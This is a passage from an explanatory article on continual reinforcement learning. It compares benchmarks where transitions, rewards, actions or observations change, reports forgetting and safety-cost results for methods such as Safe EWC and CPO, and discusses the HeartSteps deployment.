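| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.25 | −0.78 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.82 | −0.16 | 0.79 |

On the lake, the loss grows steadily as moves become less reliable. On the bridge, it is large throughout, perhaps because the agent had learned a poor policy before the environment changed. The margins of error are wide, but a formula using only the transition probabilities could not have predicted both columns.

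Telling an agent about the change also does not always help. Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notification generally improves performance, but in their tests with continuous change, the notified version scored higher in 14 of 27 comparisons, lower in 10 and the same in 3, and many of the differences were within the margins of error. The exceptions were two planning methods whose scores rose sharply when the pole's mass kept changing, from 149 to 703 for one and from 109 to 1,392 for the other.

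Other recent benchmarks change different components. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes only the observations. Each task rotates or reflects the numbers that describe the state, and a label tells the agent which task it is in. One network could learn three such tasks when trained on them together but forgot the earlier ones when trained on them in sequence, so the forgetting came from the order of training and not from incompatible tasks. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) uses an agent that crosses a plane towards a goal. One version moves the goal, which changes the rewards; another moves puddles that block the way, which changes the transitions; and a third moves both.

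| Benchmark | Component that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keplinger and colleagues | Transitions | Gravity, mass, slippery ground |
| *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* | Rewards, transitions or both | Goal or puddles move |
| Pan and colleagues, on action sets | Actions | Game controls appear or disappear |
| *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* | Observations | State readings rotate |
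| Coursey and colleagues, running robots | Transitions | Legs break and get repaired |
| Coursey and colleagues, robot arm | Rewards and transitions | Close a tap, push a button, close a drawer |

Nearly all of these add a change to a task designed for a fixed environment. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, describes the lack of benchmarks designed for continual learning as one of the main barriers to research. It recommends building on the idea of a big world simulator, discussed earlier.

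### Losing safety as well as reward

A change can make an old policy break safety rules as well as lose reward. In the benchmarks by Coursey and colleagues in the table, the running robots must obey the speed limit mentioned earlier, and the arm must not tip over a mug of coffee between it and its target. The arm does three tasks in a fixed order, then repeats the sequence once.

Several of the methods use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard defence against forgetting. After each task, it stores the network's weights θ* and estimates how much each one mattered, F. During later tasks it adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

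(λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Weights that mattered therefore change little, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Safe EWC, one of two methods the researchers propose, also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. The table compares it with PPO, a standard algorithm without any protection, and with CPO and CPPO-PID, two algorithms designed for safety in fixed environments. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to an environment and the start of the next, divided by the improvement during training.

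| Method | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: forgetting | Half-cheetah: safety cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC did best on the running robot in both forgetting and safety, but its reward was moderately lower. With the arm, it was safe mostly because it rarely completed the task, and a low safety cost means little without a high success rate. The arm's safety costs also varied so much between runs that the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

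A change can undo safe behaviour. When the task switched from the tap to the button, CPO's safety violations jumped, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task returned. On the running robot, all methods violated the speed limit more often right after a change. Scaled regret counts only returns, so it would not reflect these violations unless they were part of the reward.

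The second method Coursey and colleagues propose protects a weight less if it mattered mainly for unsafe behaviour, but doesn't push the weight towards safer behaviour. It barely reduced violations on the running robot, from 6,423 to 6,294.

They also tried adding the safety cost directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results match those of PPO with EWC to every printed digit, and the researchers suggest that the added term was too weak. More likely, the recorded cost doesn't depend on the network's weights, so adding it would leave the gradient unchanged and the network would learn exactly as before.

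In all these tests the agent knows when the task changes, and the safety rule holds only on average. The researchers point out that a single violation may be too many for something like a rocket engine. Predicting the change could help. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, which forecasts coming conditions and tightens the safety limits in advance. It also makes the agent more cautious if the agent can't adapt as fast as it would need to. In a simulated task of merging onto a motorway, LILAC+ had fewer violations than agents with fixed limits or none, and its rewards were competitive.

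### Evidence from deployed systems

HeartSteps, the activity programme described earlier, is one of the few deployed systems whose changes are well documented. Gazi and colleagues report that its developers recruited different kinds of people for each new trial, removed suggestions that didn't work, redefined the reward and added sensors.

The developers had to decide how much to carry over from one group to the next, which is the problem LRMax addresses in theory. In the first deployment, for sedentary adults, the program chose at random, with fixed probabilities, whether to send a suggestion. The developers used the data to estimate the long-term value of each action. The second deployment, for adults with high blood pressure, added these old values to the reward from each person's next 30 minutes of walking. Gazi and colleagues think the old values probably introduced some bias, because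 the people were different, though they don't say how much. They also think the old values made learning feasible with so few observations per person.

Scaled regret, like ordinary regret, can't be calculated in the field, but the developers can estimate how a different policy would have performed on the same people. To make this possible, the second and third deployments kept the probability of every action away from 0 and 1, so that the records always contain some examples of each choice. This probably reduced the short-term benefit to participants.

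Developers also build simulators from old data to choose the algorithm for the next deployment. Gazi and colleagues warn that researchers have little systematic understanding of how well this works when the population, the transitions or the available actions have changed since the data was collected. Many of these simulators assume a fixed environment, so they can't show how an algorithm would perform if the environment changed during the deployment.
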